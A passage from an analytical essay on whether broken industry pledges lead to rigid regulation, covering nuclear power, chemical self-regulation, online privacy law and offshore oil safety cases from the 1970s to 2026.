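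To separate the causes, the researchers examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor. They attributed about 30 per cent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff, including the NRC's inspectors, interrupting or slowing construction. This often-quoted figure covers only the direct costs of the containment building, which made up just 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so it doesn't apply to whole plants.

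The figure may also understate regulation's effect, even for that building. Another 30 per cent or so came from research and design changes, some of which also had safety aims. The main one was a newer design that separates the steel shell from the concrete so that air can cool the reactor naturally in an emergency. This required steel five times as thick. Some of the decline in workers' productivity, which the researchers classified separately, may also have resulted indirectly from the rules. But much of the decline came from bad management. In surveys from the period, construction workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of problems like missing tools, overcrowded work areas and clashes between crews.

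In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that the United States was an outlier. Other countries built similar reactors with less trouble, and South Korean costs fell throughout. Cost and building time both rose sharply for American plants that were unfinished when the accident happened, which suggests that the response to it raised them a lot. But one such plant in Florida was under the same federal rules, and it took only six years and cost a fairly competitive $3,100 per kilowatt, according to a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, where two of the three researchers worked.

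Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected much of this. They objected that the South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been independently audited, and that the study used overnight costs, which leave out interest as if the plant were built in one night. Suppose a company spends $1 billion evenly over the construction period and borrows at 10 per cent. The plant then costs about $1.35 billion if it takes six years and about $1.87 billion if it takes twelve. Eash-Gates and colleagues also use overnight costs, so both studies leave out the interest companies paid because of delays, including delays that regulators caused.

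Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs, partly through new requirements. But 40 per cent of the cancellations of American nuclear projects came before it. Costs were already rising in the 1970s, and growth in demand for electricity had become hard to predict. The NRC's quality standards also became more specific in that decade, so not all of the cost increase caused by regulation was a response to Three Mile Island.

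Requirements that changed during construction probably did more damage than strict requirements known in advance. The Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* describes builders reworking half-finished plants to meet new standards, but also says the effects of regulation are hard to separate from those of management and design. Safety rules were clearly a substantial cause of the rise in costs, but the evidence doesn't support a single figure for their share of it, or blaming the accident for the industry's entire decline.

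### Did reactors become safer?

The average American reactor went from several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. These shutdowns matter because the backup cooling has to work every time, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such a shutdown. The NRC's count of significant safety events also fell steeply.

Estimates of the risk of a meltdown are less certain. A 1975 government study put it at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* quotes an NRC commissioner who, in 1985, cited the agency's view that there was about a 50-50 chance of another severe accident within twenty years. About 100 reactors running for twenty years gives 2,000 reactor-years. If *p* is the yearly risk for each reactor, then (1 − *p*) to the power 2,000 is 0.5, so *p* is about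 one in 2,900, or about seven times the 1975 figure. Later estimates for individual plants are mostly below one in 10,000, though both the plants and the methods of calculation have changed.

No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weak evidence that reactors became safer. If the 1985 estimate was right and nothing improved afterwards, the country still had a one-in-four chance of avoiding a severe accident for the next forty years. The fall in emergency shutdowns is better evidence because shutdowns were common enough to show a trend.

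Every American plant came under the new federal rules and INPO's inspections at about the same time, so these trends can't show which of the two had the larger effect. Owners also had financial reasons to want fewer shutdowns.

Economists have tried to measure the effect of that financial motive. From the late 1990s, many states stopped regulating electricity prices, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept. The measures included emergency shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions by the NRC. Safety improved after the sales, and the plants also produced more electricity. In an article for LSE (2014), Hausman describes the estimates as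 noisy because unsafe events are rare.

A later paper, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected perceived errors in this kind of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was statistically significant only with 2008 and 2009 included. So the sales probably did no harm, but the evidence that they improved safety is weak. The new owners had escaped price controls but still had to obey the NRC, so neither result shows what would have happened without safety rules.

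Some rules may have made plants more dangerous. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, argue that each new safety device interacts with the rest of the plant and can create new hazards. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that the builders had added as a safety measure came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Testing can also do harm. The NRC used to require frequent tests in which operators started emergency diesel generators cold and brought them to full speed within seconds. This wore out the engines that a plant would need in a power cut, and in 1984 the NRC moved to reduce the number of tests.

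These examples show that a particular safety rule can backfire, but the fall in shutdowns and safety events suggests that the rules as a whole did not. If the tighter rules caused more deaths than they prevented, it was probably because of the energy sources Americans used in place of the reactors that companies never built.

### What happens when coal replaces nuclear power

The best measurements of this come from Germany. After an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors almost immediately and two more by the end of 2017. In a 2020 working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data to predict how the country's other power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open.

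The economists estimated that the closures removed 53.2 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 billion of this, and most of the rest came from imports, gas and lignite, a soft brown coal. By their main estimate, the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year, a loss they valued at $8.7 billion. Using a second method, based on readings from pollution monitors, they put the loss at $4.3 billion, or about 540 deaths at $7.9 million per life. They preferred the higher estimate because it covers more pollutants. They also judged that the total costs of the phase-out, about $12 billion a year, were far larger than even the highest estimates of what it saved in accident risk and waste storage.

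Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, breaks the deaths down by fuel. German hard coal plants produced 118.3 TWh a year and caused about 3,776 deaths, or 32 per TWh. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time produces 7.9 TWh a year. If hard coal plants like Germany's replaced all of that output, about 250 more people would die each year.

But those German deaths came from closing reactors, so they don't measure the harm from regulating them. The German government shut down working plants under political pressure, not because their owners found a new safety standard too expensive to meet. Estimating deaths from the American rules would require knowing how many reactors the rules stopped and what replaced them. Suppose power companies cancelled ten reactors of this size, three of them because of the rules, and coal replaced half of the electricity those three would have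 produced. The rules would then cause about 380 deaths a year (3 × 7.9 × 0.5 × 32). The three and the half are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real values.

Even so, the substitution argument is worth taking seriously. The 1985 estimate implied about one severe accident in the United States every thirty years. Over thirty years, 380 deaths a year from substitution would total more than 11,000, whereas Three Mile Island had no measurable effect on the health of people nearby. A regulator who considers only accidents will therefore miss the larger part of the danger.

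The same reasoning can favour strict rules. Germany closed its reactors because of an accident on another continent. A second American meltdown could have closed working reactors in the United States, as the companies that founded INPO feared. If the rules and inspections prevented such a meltdown, they may have saved more people by keeping coal plants from replacing those reactors than by preventing exposure to radiation.

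Japan comes closer to a case in which safety regulation caused deaths. After Fukushima its reactors stopped one by one, and they could not restart until they met new standards that took effect in 2013. The first restarted in August 2015. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found in 2019 that replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels had raised electricity prices. People then used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident. Local opposition and court cases also kept reactors closed, so the new standards were only partly responsible. Japan could also have reviewed its reactors faster, or subsidised heating, while still requiring better tsunami protection before plants restarted.

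### Looser rules, from the 1990s to 2026

American regulators eventually began to change rules that gave too much attention to minor hazards. Under a risk-informed approach, analysts identify the chains of failures that could lead to a meltdown and estimate how likely each one is, so that the regulator can concentrate on the equipment and mistakes that contribute most to the danger. Political pressure also favored changing the rules. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how the accident brought more regulation and stronger enforcement, until a Republican Congress turned against both in the 1990s. In 2000 the NRC adopted an oversight system that grades inspection findings by their effect on risk and gives more scrutiny to plants that perform poorly.

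The new system soon failed embarrassingly at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977. In late 2001 the NRC considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection, because similar reactors had developed cracks. It let the plant run until February 2002, partly based on risk calculations. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The lining held, but enforcing a fixed inspection deadline would have been safer than relying on the calculations.

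Congress went further with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to make licensing more efficient and to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its rules and set deadlines for its licensing decisions (Executive Order 14300). The largest changes were still proposals in late October 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page licensing proposal, and Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* covers another, from September 2026, that would change both licensing and oversight.

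The NRC has already finalised some narrower rules. On 22 October 2026 it finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule, which was due to take effect in late November, lets companies support a licence application with test results from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised. Companies must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety. Newsroom America also reports that on 30 October the NRC finalised a rule meant to settle most disputed licensing cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months.

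A third change affects the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that Congress created to advise on reactor hazards. The committee will now concentrate on new designs and the most significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC announced the change on 12 November as a direct final rule, a procedure agencies use to skip the usual proposal stage when they expect no serious objections.

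## Chemicals and online privacy: when industry self-regulation fell short, from 1984

Chemical companies and early internet companies both promised to regulate themselves, and both did it badly enough to disappoint people who had supported the idea. These cases are closer precedents for AI than medicines, cars or nuclear power, where no broken pledge preceded the law. But they support the claim that broken pledges lead to rigid regulation only if the disappointment came before the law and helped to cause it. The main chemical laws came before the disappointment, and the United States never passed a general online privacy law.

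### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, but the American public blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so an accident at one company damaged the reputations of the others.

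In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had a version of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The association hoped to win back the public and, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004), to avoid costly government intervention. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that citizens and officials already distrusted or thought unsafe. On that account distrust leads to pledges, rather than resulting from broken ones as in the claim.

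The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and nobody outside the company had to check the grades. The association said it would expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had held back partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

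### What the members did

King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic release reports that American factories have had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. Their data ran to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, dividing the pounds released by the smallest spill that a company must report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so ten pounds of arsenic count as much as 50,000 pounds of the alcohol. They compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

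The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than their peers, and from 1990 they improved more slowly. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by less than two. A stricter test, which in effect compared each company before and after it joined or left, found no statistically significant effect on how members did relative to their peers. Few companies changed status, though, so that test relied on little data. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that membership had done harm and more confident that it had not helped.

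A company that pollutes heavily has good reasons to join such a programme. It has the most to learn from cleaner members and is the most likely to face lawsuits, protests and inspections. Membership gives it some protection, because after an accident it can say that it followed the industry's accepted practice. This protection works as long as outsiders can't tell which members keep their promises. But a company that spends a lot on cutting pollution then gets the same recognition as one that spends nothing, so it has less reason to spend.

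Comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have had pollution that was harder to cut. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) partly addressed this by using the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, if local regulators force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining then costs the company less. Its plant in Louisiana is therefore more likely to become a member, although nothing has changed in Louisiana that would affect pollution there. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, the paper estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of decline.

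The size of that effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a somewhat smaller sample and measured pollution relative to the number of employees. It found no effect on average, and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in some versions of the analysis. But neither the draft nor the later paper found that members on average cut pollution faster.

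The evidence on accidents is more favourable to self-regulation. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66. They also estimated a reduction of 5.75 for accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes, which is hard to reconcile with a smaller reduction in accidents of all kinds. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. Even the lowest estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

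The most likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. Braithwaite saw a similar pattern in companies' voluntary programmes, which worked best against violations that cost the company money.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when companies carry out a commitment to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Self-regulation therefore worked worst for the companies that most needed to improve, and Short and Toffel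 concluded that it could not replace ordinary enforcement. An Australian study of Responsible Care, the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, suggests that most companies may keep a voluntary code only if somebody forces it on the few that would otherwise free-ride.

### The chemical safety laws

Congress passed the first of the relevant laws, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, in 1986, three years before American companies adopted Responsible Care. The act followed Bhopal and a 1985 leak from another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, that sent more than 100 people to hospital. It created the reports that King and Lenox later used. Under its reporting requirement, a factory must publish how much of each listed chemical it releases, but can release as much as other laws allow.

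In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress told federal agencies to address chemical accidents, which led to two more rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued its process safety management standard in 1992. It requires companies that keep large amounts of certain hazardous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures, train workers, maintain equipment and investigate incidents. The EPA's risk management rule of 1996 added protection for people living nearby. Companies must estimate their worst possible release, list their accidents over the past five years, and file a plan with the agency. Both rules are mainly management-based, and the second also requires disclosure. Congress did not dictate the design of chemical plants, even after a disaster that killed thousands.

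The timing also suggests that broken pledges weren't the cause. Congress passed the 1990 amendments about a year after the association adopted Responsible Care, too early to know whether members would keep their promises. Legislators had a more obvious reason to act in the October 1989 explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, which killed 23 workers.

After researchers showed around 2000 that the pledge was failing, the main result in the United States was a stricter pledge. Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000) reported that critics in Britain used the scheme's tenth anniversary to call for stronger regulation. The American industry answered King and Lenox by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005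 the association required every member to obtain independent certification, a change that *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* examines. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme.

Legally required disclosure probably made people safer by helping to reduce the industry's toxic emissions. King and Lenox found that toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. The economist James Hamilton found that when the EPA published the first figures, in June 1989, the companies named in them lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock market value that day. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had cleaned up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. But other pollution limits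 were tightening in the same years, so disclosure can't account for the whole fall.

Some of the reported fall in releases may also not be real, since the companies estimate their own releases. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors, and found that large reported reductions in some chemicals did not show up in the readings. Researchers also need production figures to tell a cleaner plant from one that merely made less, but the companies report these badly too. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that a plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

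There is less evidence on accidents. Companies covered by the risk management rule reported about 1,500 serious accidents to the EPA between 2004 and 2013, or about 150 a year, and 488 between 2016 and 2020, or just under 100 a year. There is no comparable count from before the rule, so these figures don't show how much of the decline it caused.

One known failure of the rule came from its most rigid part, the fixed list of chemicals. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The owner had filed a risk management plan for the depot's ammonia, but the chemical that exploded was ammonium nitrate, which was not on the EPA's list.

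### Privacy promises on the early web

In the late 1990s, American websites could collect personal information with few legal limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, wanted to let the industry try regulating itself. Its 1998 survey found that 92 per cent of commercial sites collected personal information and only 14 per cent disclosed anything about what they did with it. The FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children's privacy online, which Congress passed that year, and gave companies more time to protect other users' privacy voluntarily.

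Companies responded quickly, and by early 2000, 88 per cent of a random sample of busy sites had posted at least one statement about privacy. But the Federal Trade Commission's *Privacy Online* (2000) also compared these statements with four principles: a site should tell people what it collects, give them a choice about how it uses the information, let them see and correct it, and keep it secure. Among sites that collected personal information, only 20 per cent of the random sample met all four principles at least in part, compared with 42 per cent of the most popular sites. Seal programmes, in which an outside body monitored a site's compliance, covered 8 per cent of the random sample and 45 per cent of the most popular sites.

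The report also cited a survey in which 92 per cent of people in online households did not trust online companies to keep their information confidential, and 82 per cent wanted the government to regulate how companies used it. The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a general privacy law. They proposed a flexible law, "phrased in general terms" and neutral between technologies. An agency would fill in the details, and industry programmes would continue alongside it.

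Orson Swindle, one of the two who disagreed, called the report "embarrassingly flawed" in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* and objected to abandoning self-regulation. Thomas Leary agreed with part of the report. In a separate statement, published by the Federal Trade Commission (2000), he warned that a site's mere mention of privacy might make people think they were well protected. He favoured a law requiring better disclosure.

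The survey measured what companies promised on their sites, and did not test whether they kept those promises. The main problem it found was that companies had promised too little. A company that ignored its own privacy policy could already be breaking the law, because the FTC can treat a false statement to consumers as a deceptive practice, and it had brought several such cases. But the agency generally could not make a company adopt a policy, so a careful company had a reason to promise as little as possible.

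All the conditions in the claim's third step were now present. The public distrusted the companies, and the pledges had disappointed the FTC, which had asked for a law. After the administration changed, the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said in October 2001 that better enforcement of existing laws would be enough for the time being and promised 50 per cent more resources for it, according to CBS News' *A New Approach To Privacy* (2001). By the end of 2025, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law.

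Many of the industry's programmes faded as the threat of regulation receded. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) traces several of them. Advertising companies that tracked people across websites founded the Network Advertising Initiative in 1999, when the FTC took an interest in them. By 2003 the FTC had lost interest and the initiative had two members. It revived around 2008, when the FTC began asking questions again. BBBOnline, a more serious programme that checked its members and handled complaints, stopped accepting applications in 2007. Gellman and Dixon wrote for a privacy advocacy group and count any programme that closed as a failure, which is a little harsh. Still, their history fits Short and Toffel's finding that companies often neglect commitments they made under threat.

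### Where Europe's privacy law came from

The strict law came from the European Union, which had never relied mainly on voluntary promises and had adopted binding data protection rules in 1995. In January 2012 the European Commission proposed what became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), largely to update those rules for the internet and to replace the differing national versions with a single law. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance strengthened political support for the proposal. The EU adopted the regulation in 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018.

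Broken promises played a smaller part. From 2000, an arrangement called Safe Harbor let American companies import Europeans' data if they certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. Gellman and Dixon cite three studies in which many, and perhaps most, of the companies that claimed to take part did not meet the requirements. But the EU's highest court struck Safe Harbor down in October 2015 mainly because of American government surveillance, and by then the GDPR was nearly finished.

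The GDPR is strict, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but it mainly sets general principles and requires companies to assess risky uses of data in advance. It also has some specific rules, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting many data breaches to a regulator.

Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz measured the GDPR's effect on data collection, using records from a company that tracked visitors to travel websites. They compared countries inside and outside the GDPR's reach before and after it took effect. The number of visitors the company could observe fell by 12.5 per cent, which suggests that many people used their new right to refuse tracking. The remaining visitors could be tracked for about 8 per cent longer and were worth more to advertisers. The economists attribute this to people who cared about privacy and used to delete their cookies, the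 small files that identify a returning visitor. Someone who did this every week would look like four different people in a month, so if she now refuses tracking, the company loses four apparent visitors and the ones left in its data look more loyal. The number of real people tracked may therefore have fallen by less than 12.5 per cent.

On the other side, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They attributed the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that launches of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law reduced the total benefit to users by about a third in the long run. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the missing launches matter more. Developers can't easily predict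 which apps will succeed, so some of the apps that were never launched would have become popular.

Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), argued that the study probably overestimates how many apps the law drove out. The study has no control group of similar apps that the law did not affect, and it leaves out an important variable. If Google had removed many neglected apps from its store in the same months, for example, the data would look much the same. This is a serious criticism of the figure of a third, and it also makes the estimate of users' losses less certain.

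The GDPR also weakened competition. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent just after the law took effect. The websites mostly dropped small suppliers, which left Google with a larger share of the market.

None of these studies measured how often people were harmed by the misuse of their data, so they can't test the claim's last step. The app study is evidence that privacy law can reduce the supply of useful software. Even if its figures are right, they give no reason to think that Europeans ended up with less privacy than they would have had without the law.

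### The disinformation code

One European case fits the claimed sequence better. In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation, promising to act against fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent. The European Commission reviewed the code in September 2020 and found that companies applied it unevenly, lacked shared definitions and released too little data for anyone to check their results. Three months later it proposed the Digital Services Act, a binding law for online platforms. The code's weaknesses were only one reason for the law, which the Commission had planned since 2019 and which also covers illegal goods and content.

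The companies signed a much longer version of the code in 2022, with 44 commitments, and Twitter withdrew the following year. In February 2025 the Commission endorsed the code as an official code of conduct under the Act, with effect from July. Companies can still choose whether to sign, but the Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. The Commission can treat compliance with the code as evidence that they have done so. Independent auditors must check each year whether signatories keep their commitments. A platform that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

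The result is closer to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation than to a prescriptive rule, since the companies helped write the commitments that auditors now check. This arrangement also gave the companies a reason to commit to less. In January 2025, before the code gained its new status, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos and would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments.

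## Oil platforms, houses and aircraft: detailed and flexible rules compared, 1988 to 2020

The claim assumes that legislators respond to lost trust with more detailed rules, and that detailed rules are worse for safety than flexible ones. Britain replaced many detailed rules with flexible ones after its worst offshore disaster, while the United States added rules of both kinds after its own. Flexible arrangements can also fail, as they did in New Zealand's housing and in the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX.

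### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea restarted a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Fuel leaked and exploded. The explosion and the fires that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 men.

Britain regulated offshore safety mainly through prescriptive rules at the time. According to Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp's *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, these rules encouraged oil companies to aim for compliance and gave them little reason to study the particular dangers of each platform. The Kemeny Commission had found much the same problem in American nuclear power.

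Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary summarized its findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults. A court had also fined its operator, Occidental, over an earlier accident involving a breakdown of the same permit system, which was supposed to tell each shift which equipment was out of use. But the inspectors had paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. Cullen recommended that each operator give the regulator a safety case, a documented argument that its installation is acceptably safe. He also wanted new regulations that mostly set goals, though he expected to keep some detailed rules. The government accepted his recommendations.

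The old rules may not have been the main problem, however, and might have worked with better inspectors. An opposition MP said in the same debate that the government had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and quoted Cullen's view that they were "inadequately trained, guided and led". The energy secretary replied that there were now 60 inspectors, and that outside certifying bodies did much of the checking. Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), so it's hard to isolate the effect of changing the type of rule.

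### What an operator must show

The first safety case regulations took effect in 1993, and the government replaced them in 2005 and again in 2015. The latest version, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), requires an operator to show that it has:

- identified every hazard that could cause a major accident
- assessed how likely each accident is and how bad it would be
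- taken, or planned, suitable measures to control the risks
- set up adequate management and auditing, including for its contractors.

Operators must reduce risks to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable". In British law, this means a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If a second fire pump would cost £1 million, an operator can't reject it just because the expected benefit is worth £900,000, but it could if the benefit were worth £1,000.

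A new production platform may not operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case, which the operator must normally submit at least six months in advance. An independent verifier checks that safety-critical equipment is suitable and in good repair, and an independent examiner reviews the design and condition of wells. The operator arranges both checks, so the regulator does not have to inspect every valve.

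Operators must follow the procedures in their safety cases, and breaking them can be a crime. It is a defence to show that following the procedure would have been unsafe and that there was no time to revise it. The operator must review the whole safety case at least every five years. Material changes have no effect until the regulator accepts a version with the revisions clearly marked, so an operator can't legally weaken its safety case without the regulator knowing. The regulator can also demand improvements and stop the platform from operating if the operator doesn't make them. This arrangement is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation.

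### Did safety cases make platforms safer?

HSE's reviews led to physical changes. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) lists a floating platform whose operator replaced six mooring lines, and a drilling rig whose owner withdrew it from Britain after failing to show that the risks were tolerable. By March 1995, HSE had sent operators 13 notes about problems they had to resolve before it would accept a safety case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, HSE eventually accepted all 225 cases for existing installations, many only after the operators had promised major improvements.

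The evaluation put the cost of complying with the regulations at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. It also contains the best-known estimate of the benefit, a 70 per cent fall in the risk of death. This came from 13 safety cases in which operators had calculated the risk before and after planned improvements. Across the 13, the predicted number of deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction, and HSE warned that other causes, including commercial ones, had contributed to it.

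The starting figure of four deaths a year also looks too high to apply to the whole industry. These installations had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so if they were typical, about 50 people would have died offshore each year, as many as in a Piper Alpha disaster every three or four years. Britain had seen one disaster that large in more than two decades of offshore production. Either the sample was unusually dangerous or the operators' calculations exaggerated the risk. The 70 per cent fall in deaths is a prediction about a few installations, and HSE had not observed it.

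Oil and gas leaks are better evidence because they are common enough to count and can lead to explosions. Acheampong and colleagues modelled the number of leaks per installation from 1995 to 2011, allowing for each installation's type, age, location and water depth. They estimated that leaks fell by 3.2 per cent a year, or about 40 per cent over the period.

But the study has no data from before the safety case regime and no comparison with another country. The trend also loses statistical significance when the model includes oil prices. The estimates for individual years barely change between 1995 and 2004, and most of the fall comes between 2005 and 2010, so if safety cases caused the decline, they took a decade to do so. Another possible cause is an HSE campaign between 2004 and 2007, in which inspectors checked maintenance on about 100 installations. The estimate for 2011 is almost five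 times the 1995 level, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the series.

The recent record is good. HSE (2022) reports four deaths in the ten years to 2021, excluding helicopter crashes. Unvalidated figures from OEUK (2026), the industry's trade association, show no major leaks in 2024 or 2025. OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) lists one major leak in the first three months of 2026, a release of 500 kilograms of hydraulic oil on Piper B, which replaced Piper Alpha.

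Most people surveyed also favour the regime, though surveys measure only opinion. In *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations* (Burger, 2019), 20 of 21 industry respondents, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors considered safety cases the most effective way to control major hazards. The review also records complaints that the documents keep getting longer and harder to use.

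Workers can also ignore a good document. In HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025), an inspector says that most operators have broadly sound procedures for isolation (sealing off equipment before people work on it), but that staff aren't following them. HSE also found copied-and-pasted risk assessments and inaccurate plant drawings. Piper Alpha began with a failure to control maintenance work, and 37 years later HSE still considered such failures a potential cause of major accidents.

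### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosions killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and the well leaked for almost three months. The regulator at the time, the Minerals Management Service, also collected the government's revenue from oil leases, which gave it a reason to favour production.

American rules before the disaster were mostly prescriptive. They covered details including the casing of wells and the testing of blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. Shortly before the explosion, the crew lowered the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas would leak in, and misread the result. Federal rules neither required this test nor explained how to interpret it.

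In 1993 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, published a voluntary system for managing offshore safety, and the government encouraged companies to adopt it. In 2009 the regulator proposed making parts of the system compulsory, but many companies objected that the voluntary approach was working. In October 2010, six months after the disaster, the government made the whole system mandatory. Companies had to analyse hazards, control changes to equipment and procedures, train workers and audit themselves. In 2013 the government added independent audits and gave workers the authority to stop dangerous work.

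This case partly fits the claimed sequence, because a disaster led the government to replace a voluntary programme with a binding rule. But that rule was management-based, drew on the industry's own standard, and had been proposed before the disaster.

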